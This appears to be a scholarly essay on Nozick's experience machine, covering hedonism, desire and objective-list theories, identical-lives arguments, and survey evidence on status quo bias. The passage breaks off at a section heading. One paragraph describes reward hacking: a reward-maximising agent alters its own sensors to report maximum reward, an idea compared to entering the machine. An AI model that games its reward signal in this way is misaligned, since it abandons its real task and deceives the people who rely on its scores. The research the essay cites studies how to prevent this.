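# The experience machine and the preference for real over simulated outcomes

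## Nozick's experience machine and the theories it was built to test

The experience machine is an imaginary device that gives a person any experiences they want while their body floats in a tank. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) used it in *The Experience Machine*, a short section of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, to test the idea that nothing matters about a life except how it feels to the person living it. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, and for several decades philosophers took that refusal as close to a disproof of hedonism, the view that pleasure and pain alone make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. Some artificial intelligence researchers have since compared the choice to one a learning program may face when it can raise its score by interfering with the scoring instead of doing its task.

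### The machine in 1974 and in 1989

Nozick's original passage is four paragraphs long. Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, remarks that it looks like a digression from the book's main argument, though it has become perhaps the most widely discussed part of the book. Nozick asks you to imagine that "superduper neuropsychologists" can stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while you are actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. He then asks whether you would plug in.

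Nozick spends much of the passage ruling out easy reasons to refuse. In case you worry about missing some pleasure you've never thought of, businesses have researched the lives of many other people and compiled a large library of experiences. In the tank, you won't know that you are there; you will think it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so you needn't stay outside to look after them, and Nozick asks you to ignore the question of who services the machines if everyone does. A few moments of distress before plugging in shouldn't put you off either, since a lifetime of bliss would outweigh them. Nozick doesn't discuss breakdowns, but a machine that failed to deliver the experiences would not be the one he describes, and the retelling in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explicitly rules them out.

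In the 1974 version, Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, but he has you choose your experiences two years at a time, with ten minutes or ten hours out of the tank in between to pick the next batch. When he returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), he dropped the breaks and asked simply whether you would enter for the rest of your life. The later version is better because the breaks give people a reason to refuse that has no bearing on whether reality matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that some people who turned down the 1974 offer in a survey said coming out every two years would be depressing. It probably would be, but a hedonist can share that worry, since it is about unpleasant feelings.

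The 1989 version also has friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines. You won't remember entering, so knowing that a machine produced your pleasures can't spoil them. If you would hate to live to a script, you can add a random device for some uncertainty. Nozick also sets aside whether you can know that you aren't plugged in already, whether the machine's experiences make up a real world of their own, and whether anyone could build such a machine. He doesn't object to a short visit, which might be instructive or just pleasant.

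He is careful, too, about what the machine competes with. The question is not whether life in the tank beats a life of torture. It is whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best, as it should if feelings are all that count. Someone in constant pain might reasonably take the machine and still think that the best life lay outside it. To readers who would plug in without hesitation he has one request: check whether your first impulse was to refuse, and whether you then talked yourself out of it because you already believed that only experiences could matter. (A first impulse can also be plain squeamishness about electrodes, of course.)

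### What the tank leaves out

One of the three reasons Nozick gave in 1974 for refusing to plug into the machine is that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Sometimes we want the experience only because we want to do the thing itself. For example, a person may want to feel that they have written a novel only because they wanted to write one. *The Experience Machine*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, gives the similar example of solving a puzzle in a dream and waking up to find it unsolved. Nozick briefly raises the further question of why we want the activity and not merely the feeling of it, but he doesn't answer it.

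He also thinks that we want to be a certain kind of person. On his view, there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in the tank is courageous, kind, witty or loving. Such a person is an "indeterminate blob", and plugging in is "a kind of suicide". This is surely his least secure claim. A kind person is still kind while asleep, and it isn't obvious why floating in a tank should be any different. Nozick could appeal to a point he added in 1989, that a person on the machine would not seem to make any choices, let alone free ones. If the whole life is a recording, nothing in it ever requires courage. But this objection applies only to a machine that plays recordings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the machine can be redescribed so that its users make genuine choices and meet one another in a common virtual world, though many opponents of hedonism would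 still refuse to plug in.

His remaining reason is that the machine confines you to a man-made reality, "no deeper or more important than that which people can construct". It can simulate contact with something deeper but can't provide it. He suggests this is why people fight so bitterly over psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach a deeper reality. This reason will persuade only those who think there may be something deeper to reach, and Nozick claims just that many people want to leave themselves open to it.

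In Nozick's 1989 version, aliens run the machines, so "man-made" no longer fits very well, and his complaint is broader. He now writes that we value an actual connection with reality, which includes exploring it, responding to it, changing it and making new things in it, and that we want to share that reality with other people. He considers a machine that puts you and everyone you care about in the same tank, each with a matching piece of one illusion, and finds it less objectionable but still objectionable.

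### Two more machines

In the 1974 passage, Nozick considers whether another machine could supply anything the tank leaves out. His transformation machine turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, provided that you remain yourself. You could make yourself brave and witty before plugging in. Nozick says that surely no one would do this, so something must matter besides our experiences and what we are like. He also considers the reply that people object only because the experiences in the tank have nothing to do with the character of the person having them. He expects people to refuse even if the machine offered only experiences that a person with their character could have, so that a coward could not experience being a hero.

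Perhaps, then, we want to make a difference in the world. The result machine would satisfy that desire by producing any result in the world that you would have produced and adding your share to any joint effort. An example from the University of Notre Dame combines all three devices. You use the transformation machine to become a highly talented doctor, the result machine to produce a cure for the common cold, and the experience machine to experience discovering that cure through your own research. The patients get their cure, and you have the talent and enjoy the triumph, so the only thing missing is a discovery you actually made.

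This is the most useful part of the passage because it rules out concern for the patients and a wish to be talented as explanations for refusing. Nozick is disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us, and he says that "perhaps" we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality. He is confident that people would keep refusing at each stage but doesn't argue for it, so he gives a reader who would happily take all three machines together no reason to reconsider. He closes by warning that until someone works out what matters to people besides their experiences, and shows that it doesn't matter for animals too, we aren't entitled to assume that an animal's feelings are all we have to consider when deciding how to treat it.

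### The theories under test

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gift to charity. The gift may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but that leaves open whether giving it was good for the giver. The usual adjective for what is good for a person is "prudential".

Prudential hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. The greater the balance of pleasure over pain, the better the life. Friends, knowledge and success count only for the pleasure they bring or the pain they prevent. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is.

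Psychological hedonism holds that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* classes it as an empirical thesis, and notes that Bentham asserted both it and ethical hedonism, the view that only pleasure is worth having, in the first two sentences of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. The two are easy to confuse, but a person could accept ethical hedonism and still think that most people waste their lives chasing something other than pleasure.

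Prudential hedonism is one kind of mental state theory, a theory on which well-being depends only on a person's mental states, whether or not pleasure is the one that counts. On any such theory, winning a Nobel Prize makes your life better only through its effect on your mental states. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, uses a story about Sigmund Freud to show how these theories can differ. In his last illness, Freud preferred to think in torment rather than take painkillers that dulled his thoughts. A strict hedonist has to say that he was mistaken about his own good, unless the thinking brought him enough pleasure to outweigh the pain. A mental state theorist who counts clear thought as a valuable mental state can say that he chose well.

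Older objections to hedonism mostly had this limited reach. Even Nozick's own opening argument in 1989 has it. He points out that most of us would prefer a life of rising happiness to one of falling happiness with the same total. That is awkward for someone who simply adds up pleasure, but how a person's happiness changes over time is still a fact about their mental states. The machine threatens all mental-state theories at once, since by stipulation it can supply whichever mental states a theorist names.

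According to two other kinds of theory, how well a life goes can depend directly on the world outside the mind. On a desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what they want; believing that they have it isn't enough. On an objective-list theory, certain things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, are good for people even when they are neither pleasures nor satisfied desires.

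These theories disagree about how good life is for a person Nozick imagines in *The Examined Life*. The person takes pride in their artistic accomplishments, but critics and friends only pretend to admire the work and snicker behind the person's back. The person's partner seems faithful but has secret affairs, and their children seem loving but detest them. The person never finds out and is happy throughout.

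For the prudential hedonist, a deceived life is exactly as good as one with the same pleasures and no deception. Every other mental state theorist has to agree, because the person's mental states are the same in both. For the desire theorist, the deception makes the person's life worse if they wanted real admiration and love, which they didn't get, but not if they only wanted to feel admired and loved. An objective-list theorist who includes love and achievement on the list will count the deception as a loss in either case. Nozick adds that few of us would want such a life for our children, however pleasant it was.

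According to desire theories, whether the machine would be good for someone depends on what that person wants. These theories are usually thought to survive the thought experiment, since most people want to live in the real world and the machine would frustrate that desire. But some people would like to plug in. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a desire theorist seems bound to say that those people would be better off inside, which most opponents of the machine don't believe.

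### Wanting something and being better off with it

"Would you plug in?" is a question about choice, while hedonism about well-being is a theory about what is good for people. An answer to the question doesn't automatically settle whether the theory is true, because people want many things besides their own good. Hawkins reports that she would stay out because, once inside, she would never know what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know this whether or not knowing was good for her. Her refusal is sensible, and hedonism could still be true. Likewise, even a strong wish to plug in would not show that the machine was good for you, unless a desire theory is correct.

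The 1974 passage does little to separate the question of what we would choose from the question of value. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) sets out and disputes Feldman's objection that the passage never mentions well-being or value at all. It refers to what "matters to us" and what we would choose, which sounds like psychology. Bramble answers from Nozick's later book, published in 1989, and its text supports him. Nozick there calls plugging in "a question of value" and denies that the machine is inadequate merely because it fails to give us something we desire. He says that connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. On Bramble's reading, Nozick asks us to imagine choosing in order to prompt a judgement about what would be best for a person. That seems right for the 1989 book, but the four paragraphs from 1974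 can be read either way.

### Agents, reward and utility

Computer scientists face a similar choice when they design agents, which are anything that chooses actions based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, reward is the number a system receives as a score for its behaviour. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how good it is. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the program is capable enough and is designed only to maximise reward, it can alter its own sensors so that they always report the maximum. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* models this kind of shortcut with a device called a delusion box. A program whose utility function scores the position on the board would gain nothing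 by altering its sensors, because the pieces would stay where they were. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Nozick's thought experiment, saying that an agent that maximises reward would enter the experience machine, while one that maximises utility over states of the world would not.

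## The argument from refusing the machine to the rejection of hedonism

Nozick never set his argument out in steps, and philosophers who have tried to do so have produced quite different arguments. In a talk, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) list two short ones. In the first, nobody would connect to the machine, but a genuine hedonist would, so there are no genuine hedonists. This conclusion is about people, and hedonism could still be the right account of what is good for them. In the second, the vast majority of reasonable people would connect if hedonism were true, but they would not in fact connect, so hedonism is false. Hawkins examines an argument of almost the same form and finds its first premise weak, because people may refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to their own good.

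Both arguments lack a link between what people prefer and what is good for them. Some philosophers have treated that link as a matter of logic and others as a matter of evidence.

### From preference to value

As a deduction, the argument goes like this:

1. Asked to set aside their responsibilities to others, most reasonable people prefer a real life to a much more pleasant life in the machine.
2. If they have that preference, reality matters to them for its own sake.
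3. So reality is good for people for its own sake.
4. If prudential hedonism is true, only pleasure is good for people for its own sake.
5. So prudential hedonism is false.

The words "for its own sake" are needed because a hedonist agrees that contact with reality is useful. People who know about real dangers, such as a nearby cliff edge, tend to live longer and enjoy more.

Line 3 doesn't follow from the lines above it, because they describe people's attitudes and line 3 is a claim about what is good for people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the argument invalid for this reason. You can make it valid by adding the premise that whatever most reasonable people value for its own sake is good for people for its own sake. The problem is then the added premise, because majorities can be wrong about what is good for people. If most people came to care, for its own sake, about being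 famous a thousand years after their deaths, it wouldn't follow that everyone whom later generations forget has had a worse life, especially someone who never cared about fame.

The better version treats the preference as evidence. Weijers worked it out with Vanessa Schouten in 2013, and Weijers and Nicholls think it may be the best argument against hedonism that anyone has built on the machine. Slightly shortened, it runs:

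1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. Asked to set aside their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality.
3. The best explanation of that preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to them for its own sake is that reality is good for people for its own sake.
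5. It is rational to believe the best explanation of what we observe.
6. If prudential hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people for their own sake.
7. So it is rational to believe that prudential hedonism is false.

Line 1 is Nozick's stipulation. It matters more than it seems to, because people who give up a great deal of pleasure to stay in reality presumably care about reality quite a lot. Line 5 is a standard principle, but it probably needs a qualification, since the best available explanation can still be a poor one. The conclusion is therefore modest, and new evidence could overturn it.

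The argument has two explanatory steps, and each faces alternative explanations. At line 3, these are other reasons for refusing the machine. People may fear that it will break down, whatever Nozick stipulates, find the tank frightening, or be unable to put their partner and children out of mind. They may also have a status quo bias, an unjustified preference for how things already are. If one of these explains most of the refusals, line 3 is false and the argument fails.

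At line 4, the opponent grants that people value reality for its own sake but denies that this has anything to do with their own good. In an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, you want to learn the history of Rome, and someone offers you a more entertaining fake history and a button that will make you believe it. You can decline just because you want to know what happened in Rome. Carlsmith doesn't think you need a theory of well-being to justify that, and he isn't much concerned about whether to call the motive self-interested. If he is right, many people could care deeply about reality even if it doesn't make their lives go better for them.

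Hawkins thinks that anyone who argues from people's choices faces a dilemma. To show that people refuse the machine for the sake of their own good, you have to separate their self-interested desires from their other desires, but that requires a theory of well-being, which is what's in dispute. If you don't separate them, you can't tell whether people refused for their own good. This is perhaps a little too strong, because many cases are obvious without a theory. A woman who stays out of the machine to nurse her father isn't doing it for her own benefit. But the argument depends on the desire to know the truth, which is one of the hard cases.

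Baber (2008) objects more broadly, in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, that the whole thought experiment presupposes a desire-satisfaction account of well-being, so it can't support that account or any other, however people answer. The objection seems fair against the deduction, whose missing premise comes close to saying that people's desires determine what is good for them. It is less convincing against the argument from the best explanation, in which a preference is only evidence of value. You can take a friend's enthusiasm for a restaurant as evidence that the food is good without thinking that the enthusiasm makes it good.

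The argument doesn't require the machine to be a bad option. Hawkins reports that students often object that the machine might suit a homeless orphan in a slum with little hope of anything better. The students are probably right, but Nozick stressed in 1989 that the question is whether life on the machine is the best life.

### What contact with reality is

Lines 3 and 4 both depend on the idea that reality matters, and it isn't obvious what that means. Someone in the tank is a real person having real experiences, and the tank is as solid as any other tank. So the machine must take away something more specific, which philosophers tend to call contact with reality. Carlsmith points out that being in a machine doesn't by itself settle how much of this contact a person has lost. He asks four questions about any such machine:

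- Does anyone else in the simulation have a conscious mind, or only you?
- How much of what you believe about the simulation is false?
- How much of what you believe about the world outside it is false?
- Once inside, do you realise that you are in a machine?

Two cases show how much the answers can differ. Suppose five old friends retire to a simulated group of islands. Each lies in a tank and controls a body on the same islands. They all know where they are and remember deciding to go. The tides and weather follow stable rules, which one of them is slowly and correctly working out. The friends argue about whose turn it is to cook, and two of them fall in love.

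Carlsmith describes a physicist who is alone in her machine. The people she meets are crude figures with no minds, and the machine interferes with her thinking so that she finds them convincing. She is passionate about discovering the laws of her simulated world, but the machine feeds her data that are false even by the standards of the simulation. Her telescope pictures are fakes, and nobody ever ran the particle collider whose results she studies. She is delighted with her theory, which is full of mistakes in reasoning that the machine prevents her from noticing.

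The friends and the physicist could all be equally happy in their tanks, so a hedonist should rate their lives the same. But most of Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine apply only to the physicist. The friends really do things together, and any of them can be brave or unkind. They share one world with other people and understand it fairly well. They don't affect events outside the tanks, though, and they lack whatever deeper reality Nozick hoped people might reach. Someone who finds the islands as repellent as the physicist's machine apparently cares about living in the unsimulated world as such, while someone who objects only to the physicist's machine cares about company and truth and doesn't particularly object to simulation. Both would refuse Nozick's machine, so their refusal doesn't show which of these concerns they have.

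Changing one thing at a time separates the parts further. A person who spends a lifetime alone on a simulated beach, or absorbed in simulated carpentry, with no simulated people, has no false beliefs about being loved. If that life seems to lack something, the trouble is solitude rather than deception. Some false beliefs also matter little, such as being wrong about how many socks are in a simulated drawer. The physicist's errors matter because getting things right was the point of her life's work.

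The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that people in a simulation may have far more true beliefs than we tend to assume. On his view, virtual objects are real objects. They consist of data in a computer and have real effects, including on the people who see them. Someone who has always lived in a simulation and believes there is milk in the fridge may be thinking about virtual milk in a virtual fridge, in which case the belief is true if the virtual milk is there.

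If Chalmers is right, the friends on the islands aren't living among illusions. It is less clear that his view helps anyone in Nozick's machine. His view requires a lasting virtual object that causes the experiences, but Nozick's machine produces them by stimulating the brain, and there may be no milk, not even a stored description of it, while nobody is looking in the fridge. Nozick's customers have also spent years outside before they enter. Chalmers accepts that a person who moved into a simulation recently, without realising it, could be wrong about much of what is around them, because their words still refer to the kinds of things they grew up with. And if a virtual friend isn't conscious, the belief that the friend loves you is false, however real the friend is as a piece of data. So Chalmers gives us a good reason to stop objecting to virtual things merely because they are virtual,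 but the physicist's missing companions and faked evidence are as bad as before.

### Comparing two lives that feel the same

Asking people whether they would plug in is a poor test of hedonism, because the answer depends on details that Nozick left open and on motives that may have nothing to do with a person's own good. The philosopher Roger Crisp proposed comparing two whole lives instead, with nobody making a choice. Hawkins retells his comparison with twins. Molly has a wonderful life in the real world and dies at 100. Neuropsychologists take her sister Polly at birth and connect her to an experience machine, where her experience is indistinguishable from Molly's at every moment. She also dies contented at 100. The question is whether one of them had a better life than the other.

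A hedonist, like every other mental state theorist, has to answer no. Hawkins thinks that putting the question this way removes most of the earlier distractions. Both lives are over, so we needn't worry that the machine might break down. You don't have to leave your family or give up a life you have already started, which should prevent status quo bias. Your curiosity about what will happen to your friends also has nothing to do with Polly.

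Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, develops the comparison into an argument and removes further distractions. Adam has a good life of a kind common in Western countries. Bill has exactly the same experiences in a machine. Bill's mother, the only person who knew she was pregnant, dies giving birth to him, and a robot connects him to the machine. Nobody ever knows that he exists, so nobody misses him or has to look after him. The first premise is that Adam's life is better for Adam than Bill's is for Bill. The second is that if hedonism is true, Adam's life is not better for him than Bill's is for Bill. Together, these premises entail that hedonism is false.

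The conclusion follows from the premises, but a hedonist may complain that the first premise assumes it. Lin points out that in any valid argument the premises can't all be true unless the conclusion is, so that alone can't make an argument circular. It matters more whether someone could have a reason to believe the premise without already rejecting hedonism, which seems quite possible. People who have never heard of hedonism can compare the two lives and find that Adam's went better. The argument may not persuade a confident hedonist, but it can still give everyone else a reason to reject hedonism. Lin concludes that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively rule it out.

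Hawkins distinguishes two explanations, which philosophers often confuse, of why Polly's life might be worse than Molly's. The facts of Polly's life may have been bad, because she wanted to go to Japan and never went. Or the problem may have been her ignorance, because she believed she had been there. Suppose Polly has left the machine and wants a school she founded to stay open. If getting what she wants is what matters, her life goes better if the school survives, even if she dies believing that it closed. But if knowledge is what matters, she is better off knowing what happened to the school, even if it closed. Both views imply that Polly's life in the machine was worse than Molly's, so comparing the two lives can't show which view is right. A theory could also hold that getting what she wants and knowing the truth both matter.

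The philosopher Shelly Kagan raises the same question without a machine. He imagines a businessman who dies happy but, like Nozick's deceived artist, is wrong about his family and his success. His wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, his neighbours wanted his donations, and his business partner was stealing so much that the company will soon collapse. Hardly anyone thinks his life was as good as that of a man whose life felt just the same but who was right about all of it.

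Weijers and Nicholls observe that Lin's comparison already has this structure, with selfish deception in place of simulation. Kagan's case is far less outlandish than Bill's machine, but our anger at the children may affect our judgement of how well the man's life went for him. It is also hard to believe that he never noticed anything. Bill's machine avoids the first problem because there is nobody to be angry with.

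The businessman in Kagan's case does fairly well on Carlsmith's questions. He lives among conscious people in the unsimulated world and is right about nearly everything. His few mistakes concern the people and work he cared about most. If his life still seems much worse than the other man's, that is some evidence that contact with particular people and projects matters more than being in the basic physical world.

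### The freebie problem

The identical-lives comparison has a weakness that Nozick's original question doesn't. In Nozick's version, you have to give up a great deal of pleasure to stay in reality, but in Lin's you give up none. Weijers and Nicholls call this the freebie problem. Nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true, so even someone who is nearly sure of it should prefer the real life, in case reality is good for them in itself.

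A small calculation makes the point clearer. Weijers and Nicholls give both lives 7 out of 10 for experience. For reality, they give the real life 9 and the machine life 1. Suppose you are 95% sure of hedonism and leave the other 5% for a rival theory on which experience and reality count equally, so that a life is worth the average of its two scores. (The percentages and the averaging are only for illustration.)

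| | Real life | Machine life |
|---|---|---|
| Value if hedonism is true | 7 | 7 |
| Value if the rival theory is true | 8 | 4 |
| Expected value at 95% confidence in hedonism | 7.05 | 6.85 |

If you weight the value each theory assigns by your confidence in that theory, the expected value is 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 8 for the real life and 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 4 for the machine. The real life's expected value is higher by 0.2, and it would still be higher by 0.004 if you were 99.9% sure of hedonism. A preference for the real life is therefore almost no evidence of how likely you think it is that reality matters.

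A more pleasant machine might score 9 for experience. Life in it would then be worth 9 if hedonism is true and 5 if the rival theory is. For the person who is 95% sure of hedonism, its expected value is 8.8, well above the real life's 7.05. Raising the machine's score for experience from 7 to a little over 7.2 would have been enough to change that person's choice. Someone would prefer the real life to a machine that scores 9 only if they gave the rival theory more than a 40% chance of being true, so that preference would be evidence of substantial doubt about hedonism. These sums assume that a point of value is worth the same on both theories, which is questionable. The case for taking the freebie doesn't need that assumption, because the real life is at least as good whichever theory is right.

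Weijers and Nicholls doubt that Lin's comparison can teach us anything about the value of pleasure or reality. But their reasoning is about which life to choose, and Lin asks which life is better. A careful hedonist could think the two lives are probably equally good and still take the freebie, choosing the real life to be safe. That person would disagree with Lin's premise. Weijers and Nicholls reply that choosing a life, preferring it and having a gut feeling that it is better are the same in most cases. This may well be true of people filling in a questionnaire. Over 90% of respondents favoured the real life in a survey they mention by Richard Rowland, and some of them may only have been cautious. The claim is less plausible for someone who thinks about Adam and Bill for a while and finds that Bill's life seems to lack something important.

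Weijers and Nicholls also argue that comparisons of this kind would count against other theories just as easily. Take two lives in which a person's desires are equally satisfied, one very happy and the other joyless. Even a staunch desire theorist should prefer the happy one, so by Lin's method desire theories would be false too. Someone who thinks that several different things are good for people can accept this, because on that view every theory with only one good on its list is false. But they should worry that the method can be used against any list. A critic can always add some other plausible good without taking anything away, and the life with the extra good will look preferable.

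The comparison seems to show the direction of people's judgement but not its strength. It suggests that most of us aren't certain that hedonism is true and that we treat contact with reality as a plausible part of a good life. This falls well short of refuting hedonism. Carlsmith suggests keeping the two lives the same except for their contact with reality, and then adding pleasure to the deluded one. If the real life still seems better when the deluded one is considerably more pleasant, then we are doing more than playing safe in case contact with reality matters.

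Weijers and Nicholls want to build this trade-off into the test. They would describe two strangers whose lives were very different from the respondent's own. One spent a whole life in a machine that worked perfectly, never knew it, and had very positive experiences overall. The other lived in reality and had only slightly positive experiences overall. Respondents would rate how good each life was for the person living it, from 1 to 10, with ties allowed. Weijers and Nicholls say that unless the vast majority of acceptable answers rate the machine life higher, it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false. This standard is surprisingly demanding, since hedonism would fail it even if respondents split evenly.

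### Do desire theories escape?

Desire theories are usually seen as the safe alternative to hedonism, because the machine would frustrate most people's wish for a real life. Bramble questions whether this is enough. In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, Lowe and Stenberg (2017) argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theories. They raise two objections.

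One objection to desire theories closely resembles the familiar objection to hedonism. A man might think hard about what he wants and conclude that he wants certain experiences and doesn't care what causes them. The machine would give him everything he wants, so a desire theorist has to say that life in the tank is excellent for him and may be the best he could have. But if Bill's life seemed worse than Adam's because Bill had no real friends, this man's life should seem worse too, since not minding doesn't make his friends real.

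Counting only informed desires doesn't avoid the problem, since the person who wants to enter the machine knows exactly what he is choosing. A desire theorist could instead accept that entering is good for him, which isn't absurd. Carlsmith has a friend who would gladly enter a machine if the world's problems were solved, and Carlsmith is happy for him to have the chance. But this position is far from Nozick's own. He held in 1989 that connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it.

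Chalmers's view raises another difficulty for desire theories. Hawkins says that Polly's wish to visit Japan goes unfulfilled because she has only Japan-like experiences. But Polly has never been outside the machine. If it runs a lasting simulated world with a simulated Japan in it, then on Chalmers's view she may mean that place by "Japan", in which case she has been there and her wish came true, at least as far as the place is concerned. Her wish for a loving husband didn't, if there was nobody conscious for her to marry. Whether a desire theorist can say that Polly's life was worse than Molly's then depends on what Polly's words refer to and how many of her wishes were about other people. It seems odd that the value of her life should depend on what her words refer to.

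In their other objection, Lowe and Stenberg ask whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in. Suppose you could take a pill that removed your wish for real love and achievement and left you wanting only the experiences that the machine provides. You might now have many desires that the world will never satisfy, but if you took the pill and plugged in, all your desires would be satisfied. If a good life is one in which you get what you want, it is hard to see why you shouldn't take the pill.

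*The desire machine* (Forrester, 2024) describes a machine that simulates nothing and instead changes your desires until they match the world exactly as it is. You then want everything that actually happens, so all your desires are satisfied, and you sink into apathy because you have no reason to change anything. Few people would call that a good life. The machine's user need not have any false beliefs and still lives among real people, so contact with reality can't be what is missing.

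A desire theorist could reply that your present desires are the ones that count, and that taking the pill or using either machine would go against them. But desires often change without any such device. A woman of forty isn't badly off because she never became the ballet dancer she wanted to be at nine. Desire theorists need a way to discount the desires people outgrow without also discounting the ones a machine would erase.

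## Survey evidence that status quo bias explains the refusals

If you plug into Nozick's machine, you lose contact with reality and also give up the life you already have. Since the 1990s, philosophers have changed where the story starts or whose life is at stake to try to find out which of these losses puts people off.

### Status quo bias and the reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) introduces status quo bias, the unjustified preference for how things already are, with an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar as thanks for filling in a questionnaire. They could then swap by raising a card. The gifts were assigned at random, so about half the students should have received the one they liked less, but roughly 90% kept what they had.

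Californian electricity customers behaved similarly. Some had a very reliable supply, and others paid less for a less reliable one. When researchers offered them six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of customers with the reliable supply and 58% of those with the unreliable one preferred what they already had. Fewer than 6% of either group preferred what the other group had.

Bostrom and Ord use "status quo bias" only for errors of judgement, where someone wrongly thinks an option is better because it is the current one. They point out that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which isn't a mistake. Fondness is a less likely explanation for the electricity customers, since few people get attached to a tariff.

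Status quo bias arises partly because people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Weijers writes in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013) that people value a prospective gain only about half as much as avoiding an equivalent loss. Suppose the machine would take away something worth 10 to you and supply new pleasures worth 15. You would gain 5 overall by plugging in, but if you count gains at half their value, you weigh 7.5 against 10 and refuse.

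Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias in judgments about changing some quantity, such as average human intelligence. If someone thinks that raising it would be bad overall, we can ask whether lowering it would be good. A person who rejects both changes must think that the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. That is possible but unlikely, so they need to explain why, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Sometimes there is a good explanation. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body, and the drawbacks of switching to the metric system might outweigh the benefits for the United States.

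The test is hard to apply to Nozick's machine. The obvious quantity to vary is contact with reality, which the machine cuts to almost nothing in exchange for pleasure. The opposite change might be a pill that showed you exactly what your colleagues think of you and how well you sing, leaving you better informed but less cheerful. Many people would refuse both the machine and the pill. But they could reasonably explain that a few flattering illusions do them little harm, while losing everyone they know would harm them greatly. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test gives a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large, and entering the machine would change almost everything about a person's life. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognised, and that they missed a way to provide the explanation it requires.

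### Learning that you are already inside

Adam Kolber proposed a reverse experience machine in 1994. You learn that you are already in the machine and must decide whether to leave, which would mean giving up a good deal of pleasure. Kolber keeps the same two options and changes which one you start with. The EA Forum's *Reversal test*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, distinguishes this from Bostrom and Ord's test, which considers pushing a quantity further in the opposite direction. Someone who can't decide whether to move to a new city can use Kolber's approach by imagining that they already live there and asking whether they would move back.

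Kolber guessed that most people would decline to enter the machine and would also decline to leave it. The psychologist Joshua Greene independently made the same suggestion in 2001. A person who gives both answers is keeping their current situation each time, rather than consistently choosing reality or pleasure. If people cared only about pleasure and reality, about the same share should choose reality whether the scenario starts them inside the machine or outside it.

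Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, published an experimental test in 2010. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and apologises for a mix-up. He says that your brain is connected to an experience machine and your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave each version of the story to about 24 undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy. The versions differed in what the students learned about their real lives.

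| What the students learned about their real life | Chose reality | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| It is "not at all like the life you have experienced so far" | 41% | 59% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% | 87% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

The prison result is the most dramatic but probably the least informative, because people who care deeply about reality can still prefer a pleasant illusion to years in a cell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the 13% who chose reality in that case with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine, and treats the drop as a sign of status quo bias.

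The Monaco result is more puzzling. Half the students chose to stay, although anyone who values reality has a reason to leave, and so does a hedonist who expects a rich artist to have a more pleasant life. De Brigard argues that they valued the life they knew, even though it was virtual. Some may also have doubted that they would enjoy being a rich artist in Monaco, which would make staying sensible.

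The two neutral versions make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether students were told that life outside was unfamiliar. Of those told, 59% stayed, compared with 46% of those not told, as status quo bias would predict. But in groups of about 24, that is a difference of only three students. The 54% who left when they knew nothing about their real lives and the 50% who left for Monaco differ by one student. The Monaco figure itself is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30% to about 70%.

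De Brigard also never tested Nozick's own scenario, so his experiment had no baseline. The best available substitute is a later survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers, in which 84% chose reality in Nozick's version. Weijers warns that nobody knows how much of the gap between his figure and De Brigard's comes from differences in their samples and survey methods.

*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) takes up Weijers's point that De Brigard's stories reverse status quo bias rather than remove it, because the machine is now the familiar option. This problem would remain even with a perfect baseline. If the pull of the familiar is equally strong in both directions, the unbiased share preferring reality should lie about halfway between 84% and De Brigard's neutral results, or somewhere between 60% and 70%. This estimate is rough because it mixes two samples, but it suggests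 that even if De Brigard's findings are correct, a clear majority could still prefer reality, though not the overwhelming majority that philosophers used to assume.

### From Nozick's scenario to a stranger called Boris

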